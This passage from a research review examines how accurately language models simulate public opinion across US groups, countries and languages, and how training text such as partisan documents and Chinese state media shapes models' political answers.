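| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Winners predicted correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared miss), which gives large misses more weight. An error of 8.3 points in the margin means an error of about 4 points in each party's share. Verasight calculated the errors from preliminary returns.

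Much of the synthetic forecast's error was a lean shared across the races, and real polls had the same problem. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, found that polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage. With the average lean subtracted from every race, the typical error was about 6 points for the synthetic forecast and 5 for the polls. The polls were better, but the test cannot show precisely by how much, because it covered only 14 races and the two methods differed by only one correctly predicted winner.

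The synthetic respondents reproduced the direction of most demographic divides. Their estimates for groups correlated with those of the CNN Voter Poll at 0.79 but understated the differences between groups. They were least accurate for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

The forecast leaned towards the Republicans, although a corpus dominated by liberal writers might have been expected to push it towards the Democrats. This does not rule out a liberal bias in the corpus, because Verasight had matched the simulated electorate to an election that Trump won, and a model could have relied too heavily on how people voted then. The errors are also largest for the groups for whom a past vote or a party is least informative.

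### Results in the models' favour

Hou and Wang review results that are more encouraging. On several Pew surveys, language models estimated overall percentages better than an even split, a bell-shaped distribution or the average of earlier results, but they still misjudged differences between the parties. This is compatible with Pew's figure of a 12-point error, since a prediction can beat simple guesses and still be too inaccurate to replace a poll.

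Models also predict a person's answers more accurately when given more information about that person. Hou and Wang describe an experiment by Park and colleagues (2026) with 1,052 American adults. Given only demographic facts, a model correctly predicted 60.4% of participants' answers to General Social Survey questions that were withheld from it. Given interviews and other survey answers, it predicted 72.8%. Participants who were asked the same questions again repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the best predictions came within 7 percentage points of a realistic upper limit. However, the improvement required extensive information from each participant, which removes much of the saving that makes simulation attractive. Predictions of economic choices with real payments improved less.

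Hou and Wang reviewed 27 studies from several countries that compared models with human answers or behaviour. Twenty-three examined overall distributions of answers, and 19 examined differences between groups. They conclude that models can approximate some overall distributions, but that accuracy varies with the question, the year and the method, and that small groups need to be tested separately.

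Evidence from the United States suggests that language models can give useful national estimates on familiar questions where an error of a few percentage points is acceptable. It gives much less reason to trust their estimates for small groups or new questions, even when the national totals are accurate.

### Are the badly predicted groups missing from the corpora?

If under-representation in the corpus were the main cause of the errors, models should be consistently worse for groups that write little of it. Some results fit this prediction. Ratto found larger errors for people with less education and lower incomes, and Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* reports that the digital twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) were more accurate for people with high education and income. Audits suggest that such people also have an advantage in the corpora. Gururangan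 and colleagues, for instance, found that a reconstruction of GPT-3's quality filter gave higher ratings to school newspapers from richer and better-educated areas.

The full list of badly predicted groups is harder to reconcile with the audits.

| Study | Groups with especially poor predictions |
|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | People over 65, Mormons, widowed people |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Republicans, Black adults |
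| Verasight, Senate races | Young voters, independents, people who did not vote in 2024 |
| Ratto | People with less education, lower incomes or no work; racial and ethnic minorities |

OpenAI used votes on Reddit to choose web pages for its early corpora, and most Reddit users were young, according to a 2016 survey that Gururangan and colleagues cite. Yet the Senate forecast was especially inaccurate for young voters. Pew found large errors for Republicans, but Morris and colleagues found a larger error for Democrats than for Republicans, and the smallest for independents, at 10.4 points. So the same group can be among the best or the worst predicted, depending on the questions and the method.

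Some groups are also harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the corpus. For example, a forecaster has little information for predicting the opinions of a young independent who did not vote in the last election. Survey results for small groups are also noisier, which makes any prediction look less accurate. Within the corpus, the amount of text by a group's members may matter less than what other people write about them. If a model answers mainly from the label in its prompt, as Wang and colleagues found, it may have learned what to associate with "Mormon" from people who are not Mormons. Adding more text by Mormons might correct this, but measuring how much of the corpus they wrote would not reveal the problem.

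A direct test would compare how much text each group wrote with the model's error for that group, while allowing for how divided the group is and how well its members' traits predict their opinions. Web pages seldom identify their authors well enough for this. Ratto offers an indirect clue, since different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. If the leading models were trained on much the same web text, a shortage of text by that group should tend to push their errors in the same direction. Their developers do not disclose the corpora, so the disagreement could come from differences in the text or, equally, from post-training.

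## Comparisons across countries and languages

Auditors can rarely tell which web pages Mormons or older Americans wrote, but they can count the pages in Finnish or Arabic. Comparing countries and languages is therefore a better way to test whether a shortage of text makes predictions worse. If it does, models should be less accurate about countries less connected to the English-speaking web. Several large comparisons find roughly this pattern, with some exceptions. However, countries with little text on the web also tend to be poorer, and there is often less published polling about them.

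### Default opinions close to American ones

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published an early large comparison, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They assembled GlobalOpinionQA, 2,556 multiple-choice questions that Pew and the World Values Survey had asked in many countries, and compared the answer probabilities of one of the company's post-trained models with the distribution of answers in each country. When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking the model how someone from a particular country would answer moved its answers towards that country's opinions, but some of the new answers reflected stereotypes.

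*Which Humans?* (Atari and colleagues, 2023) had an OpenAI model answer World Values Survey questions 1,000 times and compared the results with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. However, the index of cultural distance is also built from World Values Survey answers. If a model gave the average American answer to every question, its similarity to other countries would fall with their distance from the United States almost by definition.

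In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, against survey data from 107 countries and territories. They used ten questions that place a country on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. By default, all five models landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They then tried cultural prompting, a persona prompt that tells the model to answer as an average person from a named country. This moved the three newest models closer to the values measured by the surveys for 71% to 81% of the countries and territories, but not for the rest.

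These default opinions are weak evidence of how well a model can predict a given population's opinions. A model that answers like an American when the prompt names no country may still predict Egyptians' answers accurately when asked to.

### Accuracy when the model knows the country

In *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias*, Sinacola, Pachot and Petit (2025) gave five small open models the demographic profiles, including country, of 384 World Values Survey respondents per region. The models predicted each respondent's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions.

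| Region | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Europe | 67.6 |
| Latin America | 66.5 |
| North America | 65.4 |
| East Asia | 62.6 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 59.3 |
| North Africa | 55.9 |
| Southeast Asia | 55.6 |
| South Asia | 54.5 |
| Middle East | 54.0 |

Among religious groups, Catholics had the highest score, at 66.0%, and Muslims the lowest, at 55.1%. The gaps are large, but distance from the English-speaking web cannot explain why Latin America scored slightly higher than North America. Scores like these also depend on how much people agree with each other, since always picking the most common answer works better in a region where most people give that answer.

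In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models' errors tended to be larger in countries with lower incomes, less human development and less internet use. But the pattern differed between models. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B had their largest errors in Ethiopia, while Gemma 3 27B had its largest in Mexico and its smallest in Iraq.

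Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are considerably more satisfied with their lives than their incomes, health and other traits would suggest. All four models missed this, although Spanish is one of the largest languages on the web. After adjustment for these traits, countries' actual average life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American average to 1.0 above it, while the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of it.

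An excess of text from rich countries does not easily explain the errors about income either. Income matters more for life satisfaction in less developed countries than in highly developed ones, but the models predicted nearly the same effect in both, overestimating it in rich countries and underestimating it in poorer ones. If they had learned the rich countries' pattern and applied it everywhere, their predictions for rich countries would have been right.

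Newer models also predict individual answers poorly. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested two Claude and two Llama models on 16 World Values Survey questions from 63 countries. When the models gave a single answer per person, they were right 17% to 25% of the time. A lookup of the most common answer among real people with similar demographics, starting with their country, was right 38.8% of the time. On ten questions from the US General Social Survey, the best model tied with such a lookup. This suggests that models are weaker outside the United States, but the international questions also had longer answer scales, which make an exact match harder.

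Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, separated the effect of a country's name from that of other personal details. Two small open models simulated respondents' answers to 42 questions from the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. When the prompt gave only a person's sex, age and birth year, the country averages from one of the models, Qwen 2.5-7B, had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised this to 0.52. The model did no better with a full profile that also covered education, income and politics.

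The average of a country's neighbours predicted its opinions better than either model did. For 41 of the 42 questions, it estimated levels of opinion more accurately than Qwen with full profiles, with a typical error of 5.6% of the answer scale compared with 18%. Qwen's errors did not differ clearly between Western and Eastern Europe. Finland, which has fewer than six million people and its own language, had the highest correlation between real and simulated answers across the questions, and Bulgaria had the lowest.

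Whether models shrink or exaggerate the differences between countries depends partly on the measure. Wang and Pataranutaporn's team found that models shrink them, and *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using 150 everyday scenarios. But Chen and colleagues found that country predicts a simulated person's answers far better than a real person's. These findings can both be true because Chen and colleagues measured the share of all variation that lies between groups. If real country averages have a standard deviation of 1 and people within each country have a standard deviation of 2, country accounts for 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variation. If a model reduces both standard deviations to 0.5, the country averages are closer together, but country accounts for 50% of the variation. The choice of measure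 cannot fully explain the disagreement, since Chen and colleagues also found that models exaggerated the absolute gaps between demographic segments.

### Singapore, South Korea and Chile

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey into 98 overlapping groups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion. Models had to predict each group's most common answer to each of 214 questions. GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time. The models did best for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and Lam and colleagues report that the predictions were much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

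Chinese people make up 77% of the Singaporean respondents and Malays 12%, so a shortage of text by Malays could explain part of this. But Christians are also a minority in Singapore. English-language text may cover their views better than those of Buddhists or Muslims, in which case the amount of relevant text would matter more than the size of the group.

In Lam and colleagues' own test with GPT-5.4, respondents rated divorce on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Real Singaporeans gave it an average of 4.14 and simulated ones 6.24. Real respondents were also much more doubtful than simulated ones that immigration had given asylum to persecuted people. An excess of text by socially liberal Western writers could cause errors like these. But every simulated Singaporean also said that benefits fraud was never justifiable, when the real average was 2.51. The excess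 of Western text does not explain this, because no country's writers are unanimous about benefits fraud. More plausible causes are post-training that teaches a model to condemn wrongdoing and a tendency to give the most likely answer every time.

*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with EXAONE, a model from the Korean company LG. About 8,000 personas per model answered questions from the Korea Media Panel Survey. Most of the comparison concerns behaviour, such as whether people use YouTube or generative AI, rather than opinions. EXAONE's estimates for eight services were off by an average of 13.8 percentage points and Gemini's by 17.0. EXAONE's advantage did not extend to attitudes to new technology, where the two models had almost the same average error, about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and EXAONE was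 worse at ranking the attitudes by strength.

Gemini was most accurate for people aged 70 and over, with an average error of 11.5 points, compared with 20.5 for people in their 40s. It underestimated short-video use among men in their 40s by 65 points, while EXAONE overestimated social network use among women aged 70 and over by 42 points. Both models greatly overestimated teenagers' use of generative AI, partly because every simulated teenager was 19, while the real ones were as young as 10. Older people presumably write less online than people in their 40s, so Gemini's accuracy did not rise with the amount of text each age group writes. Kim and Cho think Gemini exaggerated the association between digital services and youth.

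*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared language models' predictions with a face-to-face probability survey of 1,482 Chilean adults. On trust in political parties, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each matched 94% of people's answers and had a precision of 0.883 (the share of a model's predictions of each answer that are right, averaged according to how common each answer is). A program that predicted the same answer for everyone would get almost exactly these scores if 94% of respondents had chosen that answer, because its precision would be 0.94 × 0.94. The models had probably learned that Chileans distrust parties, but the scores don't show that they could distinguish one Chilean from another.

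GPT-4o-mini did best for Chileans aged 45 to 59, scoring 3.4 points higher than for those aged 18 to 29. The estimated score was lowest for the youngest group, but not clearly lower than for people aged 30 to 44 or over 60. The researchers found no significant difference in scores between men and women or between urban and rural residents. They did not test education or social class, where differences in who writes online might matter more.

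### Asking in the country's language

A model can become fluent in a language without learning what its speakers think. It could learn Korean from manuals, novels and translated news, for example, which need not contain ordinary Koreans' opinions. Burkert and colleagues found that translation quality rises with a language's share of Common Crawl, but the accuracy of opinion predictions may not.

Asking in a country's language could still help, because the language is a clue to who is answering. Someone answering a question in Turkish, for example, is probably Turkish. But the language often does not identify a single country. Arabic is spoken in Egypt and many other countries, and Spanish is spoken in both Chile and Mexico. Some web text in smaller languages is also translated from English, so it may reflect the opinions of English-speaking writers.

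Evidence on the effect of prompt language is mixed. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish and found that the model's answers did not necessarily become most similar to those of people in Russia, China and Turkey. Wang cites another test in which the language of the prompt did not affect the quality of survey predictions.

In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), AlKhamissi and colleagues gave four models personas based on World Values Survey respondents in Egypt and the United States, then asked them the survey's questions in both Arabic and English. The models' answers were generally closer to those of real respondents when the question was in the country's dominant language. Models whose pretraining included more of that language also tended to match respondents more closely. One of these was AceGPT, a version of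 Meta's Llama 2 trained further on Arabic text. Its developers had also post-trained it on Arabic instructions and local preferences, so its advantage for Egypt cannot be attributed to the corpus alone.

Libovický also found that most models matched a country's answers better when the question was in that country's language. The effect was strongest in EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, where the correlation between using a country's language and matching its answers reached 0.37. It was weaker in Qwen, a Chinese multilingual model. Libovický takes the results as evidence that prompts in English, Czech and German produce answers closer to Western surveys than to surveys from Iran or China. A model that resembled Westerners in every language would also produce some of this pattern, so the correlation probably overstates how much accuracy improves when a model simulates people in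 their own language.

Kim and Cho's experiment suggests that a model can be fluent in a language without knowing how its speakers behave. They asked all their questions in Korean, using the survey's own wording, which describes short videos as a kind of "OTT service". In Korea, "OTT" suggests subscription services such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho replaced the term with YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok, the share of Gemini's personas who used short videos rose from 31.6% to 76.8%. Among real Koreans who watched online video services, 69.6% said yes to the original question. Gemini seems to have been less accurate about Koreans because it followed the term's usual Korean meaning. The persona and survey figures cover slightly different groups, and Kim and Cho ran no English version, so they could not test whether asking in Korean helped overall.

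### Wealth, survey quality, translation and published polls

The effect of national wealth on model accuracy is difficult to separate from the effect of the amount of training text. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that models estimate people's beliefs about others' support for climate action more accurately in countries with higher incomes and more internet use. Internet use explained between 8% and 24% of the variation in error between countries, depending on the model, and income per person explained between 11% and 27%. A shortage of training text should be more closely related to internet use than to income, but these figures are too similar to separate the two explanations.

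Wealth can also help predict opinion directly. In Wang's European data, a simple statistical model based on region and income per person ranked countries better than the language models did. A language model could therefore predict opinion in a rich Nordic country fairly well from its wealth and region alone, even if the training data included nothing written by its people.

Errors in a survey can make an accurate prediction look wrong. Sampling error is not a serious problem in the European Social Survey, where comparisons between countries from two random halves of the human sample had a median correlation of 0.98. But this check would not detect errors caused by people hiding their views from interviewers, because both halves would share them. Such errors are a greater concern where the press is not free and people may give answers favourable to the government.

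The wording and format of translated questions can cause large errors. European respondents heard the full question in their own language and saw a card with labelled answers, whereas Wang's models received a shortened English version of most questions and a range of numbers. Qwen ranked countries in roughly the reverse order on 11 of the 42 questions. The correlation with the real ranking was −0.82 for the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of the 11 questions, a higher number meant less of what the question asked about. In a follow-up test on 22 questions, when the ends of the scale were described in words, naming the country no longer shifted most of these rankings in the wrong direction. Without that test, the reversed rankings could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model had learned a false picture of Europe from its corpus.

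Training corpora may also contain fewer published polls about some countries. Wang's models did particularly well at predicting trust in the police, parliament and the courts, which pollsters and commentators often compare across countries. They did badly at predicting how safe people feel walking home after dark, for which there is no familiar ranking. Wang suggests that models reproduce what is publicly said about a country more than what its residents report about themselves. If so, the corpus is still at fault, but adding one good poll might help more than adding more posts by ordinary people. The explanation is tentative because many of the badly predicted questions also had reversed scales, which may have caused the errors.

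### Prediction error and the amount of text

None of these studies measured how much of a model's actual training text came from each country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) came closest. It compared how well models matched each country's values with the share of web content in that country's main language, and found a very strong correlation. However, the United States was far above every other country on both measures, and one such outlier can produce a strong correlation even when the other countries show no relationship. How well models matched a country's values also correlated strongly with the size of its economy.

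If a shared corpus caused the errors, models from different companies should make similar ones. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) compared models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with people in nine countries on the importance of eleven aspects of their culture. The models' errors correlated with one another at about 0.97, which the paper attributes to their training. But much of this agreement may arise because each error is a model's estimate minus the same human figure. If two models each rated all aspects as equally important in every country, their errors would correlate perfectly, whatever text they had learned from.

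Models also match opinion in some countries much better than the amount of text in those countries' languages would suggest. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, answered unexpectedly like people in Slovakia and Mongolia. The paper suggests that the model learned about these countries from regional media or from text in related languages, and concludes that corpus size is not enough to estimate cultural alignment. For Mongolia, a simpler explanation is the even spread of opinion that Liu and colleagues found.

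## Tracing opinions to the training text: document counts and training experiments

Counting pages by language or country shows how much people wrote, but not which opinions they expressed. With an open corpus, researchers can look for the opinions directly. Some have counted the documents on each side of an issue and checked whether the answers of models trained on that text favor the more common side. Others have trained a model on extra text from a known source and measured how its answers changed.

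### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) counted political documents in the training text of three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia). They chose these models because their training text is public and their pretraining corpora hardly overlap.

The researchers took random samples of documents, excluding non-English text and collections of code and mathematics. The sample from Dolma 3, the main corpus for OLMo 3, contained 473,837 documents, and the others ranged from about 145,000 to 224,000. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. A document counted as political if either model labelled it left- or right-leaning. When the two models gave opposite leanings, the researchers used Gemma's label.

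| Training data | Used for | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, most of pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Example dialogues | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
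| Preference data | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones everywhere. The post-training data were the most lopsided, but less than half as much of that text was political.

The classifier missed a larger share of left-leaning text than of right-leaning text. On US news articles that people had labelled, it found 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On a small set of web documents, the figures were 81% and 89%. Correcting for these misses alone would raise Dolma 3's ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text from 1.77 to between 1.9 and 2.3.

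Neutral documents mislabelled as political could push the ratio the other way. About 94% of Dolma 3's documents were neutral, so even a low error rate on them would add many documents to the political total. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of the neutral documents as left-leaning, those documents would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning count, and without them the ratio would be about 1.3.

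Ceron and colleagues also matched the political documents to 94 American news outlets. In the three corpora that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of the matching documents. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) leaned left, so a corpus with the same number of articles from every outlet would have given nearly the same result.

The count also mixes the positions people take with the subjects they choose to write about. Left-leaning documents were more often about minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones were more often about markets, taxes, Christianity and guns. Ceron and colleagues compared left-leaning documents with right-leaning ones and did not compare the text with a survey, so the ratios do not show whether the text is to the left of the public.

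### From the text's stances to the models'

To compare the text with the models, Ceron and colleagues measured both on eight broad policies, including environmental protection, limits on migration and free-market economics. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy, and the researchers calculated a stance for each corpus:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

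A stance of 1 means that every document with a position supported the policy, and −1 means that every one opposed it. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, so the stance is (839 − 217)/(839 + 217), or 0.59. For free-market policy, 397 documents were in favour and 1,153 against, so the stance is −0.49.

The researchers then asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. One statement proposed free childcare for all parents for at least three days a week. Each model responded to each statement 2,160 times, using six versions of the statement and twelve sets of instructions, with thirty repetitions of each combination. The researchers used these responses to score the model's stance on each policy, also from −1 to 1.

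The correlation between the two sets of stances averaged 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with its training data. The highest was 0.96, between OLMo 3 after its first stage of post-training and the example dialogues from that stage. The lowest was 0.66, between Pythia and the Pile. Pythia gave many unusable answers, and with only eight policies to compare, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.93, so its stances may be unrelated to those in the Pile.

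A high correlation over these eight policies is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers count support for four of them as left-wing and for the other four as right-wing. Suppose a corpus has a stance of 0.5 on each left-wing policy and −0.3 on each right-wing one, while a model's stances are 0.8 and −0.1. The correlation is exactly 1, although the two share only a lean to the left. Anything that made the model lean left, including post-training, would produce the same result.

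The seven correlations are not independent tests either, since five of them involve versions of OLMo 3. The corpora are also so similar that the correlations cannot show which text a model learned from. RefinedWeb's stances correlate with the Pile's at 0.997, and Falcon2's correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.88. Falcon2's correlation with the Pile, which it was not trained on, must therefore be between about 0.84 and 0.91.

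Ceron and colleagues' best evidence that pretraining has an effect is that OLMo 3's base model already had a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3 before any post-training. They do not claim that the text caused the models' opinions.

### Closer to the text than to the public?

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) compares models with both their training text and a survey of Americans. The survey asked about 32 issues that the US Supreme Court had decided, and at least 1,500 people answered each question. One question was whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court ruled against such a ban, and 53.6% of respondents agreed, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

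Xu and colleagues asked eight post-trained models the same questions. They also searched five open corpora for documents containing keywords on each issue or the names of the parties to the case. They used Llama 3 70B to rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, and took the average rating as the corpus's position.

Two early OLMo models had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, the corpus they were trained on. Most of the eight models had no significant correlation with the public or with either party's supporters. The OLMo models and GPT-4o correlated significantly more strongly with three of the corpora than with any of the human groups. But Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with a version of its training corpus and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

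If models learn their opinions from unrepresentative text, they should resemble that text more than they resemble the public, as the OLMo models do. But of the eight models, Xu and colleagues had the exact training corpus only for the OLMo models. GPT-4o also resembled the open corpora, but OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. Llama 3 70B rated the documents and was also one of the models tested, so a slant in how it processes political text could raise its own correlation with the corpora. Such a slant is possible because its ratings of a sample of documents correlated at only 0.68 with a human annotator's.

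The models were also giving their own default opinions, so the test does not show how accurately any of them would predict the survey.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) extends the comparison with the Court to newer models. Its current version places 32 models and 15 justices on a single left-right scale, using 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026. Every model is to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. However, the survey that Xu and colleagues used found the Court more conservative than the public, so a model to the left of Roberts could still be close to the average American.

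Document counts can also differ between studies. *From Data to Model in Bias*, by You, Lee and colleagues (2026), used language models with different personas to label text from C4 on 15 political topics. C4 leaned clearly to the left on social topics such as abortion and gay rights, but was fairly balanced on economic ones. But in RefinedWeb, Ceron and colleagues found almost three documents against free-market policy for every one in favour. Both corpora are filtered versions of Common Crawl, so much of the difference may come from the choice of topics and the instructions to the labelling models. For example, one study might count a document that criticises a company's prices as opposition to free markets, while the other might count it as neutral.

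You et al. also report that C4's leanings correlate with models' answers and that further training on the text affects those answers. They take this as evidence that political bias can pass from a corpus to a model.

### State media and the answers of chatbots

Changing the training text tests cause and effect better than counting documents in it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) combines such an experiment with five other studies. The first five of the six studies concern China, where the central government directs newspapers to print articles that follow its scripts.

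The first study looked for state-coordinated text in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. The researchers had 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for documents that shared long word sequences with these articles, and found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%.

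Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest presumably spread through copying and quotation, so counting state outlets' own pages, as Li and colleagues did for 136 countries, would miss most of this text.

The companies behind commercial models do not publish their corpora, so the second study tested what the models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages no more often than this, so their training text very likely included state-coordinated articles or copies of them.

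The third study was an experiment in which Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version received scripted news, another received unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third received random web pages from CulturaX that did not match the state-coordinated text. All the versions, including one without the extra Chinese text, then received the same English-language training in following instructions.

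The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text had no effect, each version would have given the more favourable answer about half the time. The version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles did so in almost 80% of comparisons. The unscripted news and the random web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Since the two kinds of news covered similar events, the scripts' wording or framing probably explains at least part of the difference between them.

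In one example, the researchers asked the models whether China was an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on random web pages both answered that it was. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country".

The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese, and was fairly strong in Japanese but weaker in Korean. English answers changed too. Text in one language can therefore affect answers in other languages, though it has the most effect on answers in the same language.

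These figures show how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. The experiment also probably exaggerates the effect a few thousand articles would have in normal pretraining, because the model was trained on the scripted articles last, and recent text tends to have more influence than earlier text. The model had also been trained on little other Chinese text that could counteract them. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they acknowledge they do not know how closely the experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

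The fourth study compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, both in the same language, without knowing which had originally been in Chinese. On questions about China, they found the Chinese answer more favourable to the country 75.3% of the time. On other questions, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When language models did the judging, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in between. The larger model in each family had the bigger gap.

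The researchers had written those questions themselves, so in the fifth study they used questions from real users. They took 822 questions about Xi or the Chinese Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The commercial models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

The sixth study looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, so the country's own media probably supplied much of the political text in that language. Waight and colleagues asked four GPT and Claude models about each country's politics in its language and in English, using 4,941 questions in all. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the English answer. For countries with the freest media, there was little difference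 between the languages, or the English answer was slightly more favourable. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese.

The models in the paper were out of date by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated the tests on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their article for the political science site Good Authority, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language. Newer models also completed far more of the Chinese state media phrases than the older ones did. This does not necessarily mean that the share of state media in the corpora has grown, because more capable models generally memorise more of their training text.

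### Other reasons for a gap between languages

A gap between a model's answers in two languages could have causes other than state media. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including what ordinary people choose to write about politics. Post-training could also contribute, because a model trained mostly in English to discuss governments critically may do so less in Turkmen or Vietnamese.

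The developer matters too. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek gave the more favourable answer about China on 99% of questions, whether in English or Chinese. The two companies may have trained on different text, and the Chinese government can also regulate DeepSeek directly. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) compared American and Chinese models in both languages and found that, on US governance and foreign policy, a model's origin predicted its slant better than the prompt's language did.

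The case that state media influences commercial models therefore depends on how well the studies fit together. State-coordinated text is common in an open corpus, commercial models have memorised some of it, and adding it to a small model makes the answers more favourable, especially in Chinese. Commercial models have a similar gap between languages. These findings make an effect on commercial models likely but do not establish its size. To measure the effect, a researcher would need a version of GPT or Claude trained without the state media.

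### Earlier experiments with partisan text

Researchers had already tried changing models' politics through their training text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six partisan collections of news and social media posts. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that scores economic and social views from −10 to 10.

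Most of the changes in the models' scores were small. Social media text moved RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points, and news text moved it by 0.64. Some shifts were hard to explain. After training on right-wing Reddit posts from after Donald Trump took office in 2017, RoBERTa's economic score was further left than after training on earlier posts from the same source.

The questionnaire itself may be part of the problem. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that further training on political text did not change models' scores differently from further training on neutral text. Further training can therefore change a model's score whatever the text is about, so an experiment needs to compare the text being studied with other text, such as the unscripted news and random web pages that Waight and colleagues used.

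### Does better-matched text improve predictions?

The experiments give good evidence that training text can change a model's opinions, but much less evidence that training on text more representative of a population makes the model's predictions about that population more accurate.

State-scripted articles do not represent what ordinary people write, but training on them could still improve a model's predictions of public opinion. Suppose that 80% of a country's people tell pollsters that they trust the government, and that a model estimates 60%. Adding more of these articles to the training data might raise the estimate to 75%. The estimate would then be closer to the survey result, perhaps because people read the same articles or hide their criticism from interviewers. Waight and colleagues did not compare the models' answers with surveys, so their results do not show whether state media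 make predictions of public opinion better or worse.

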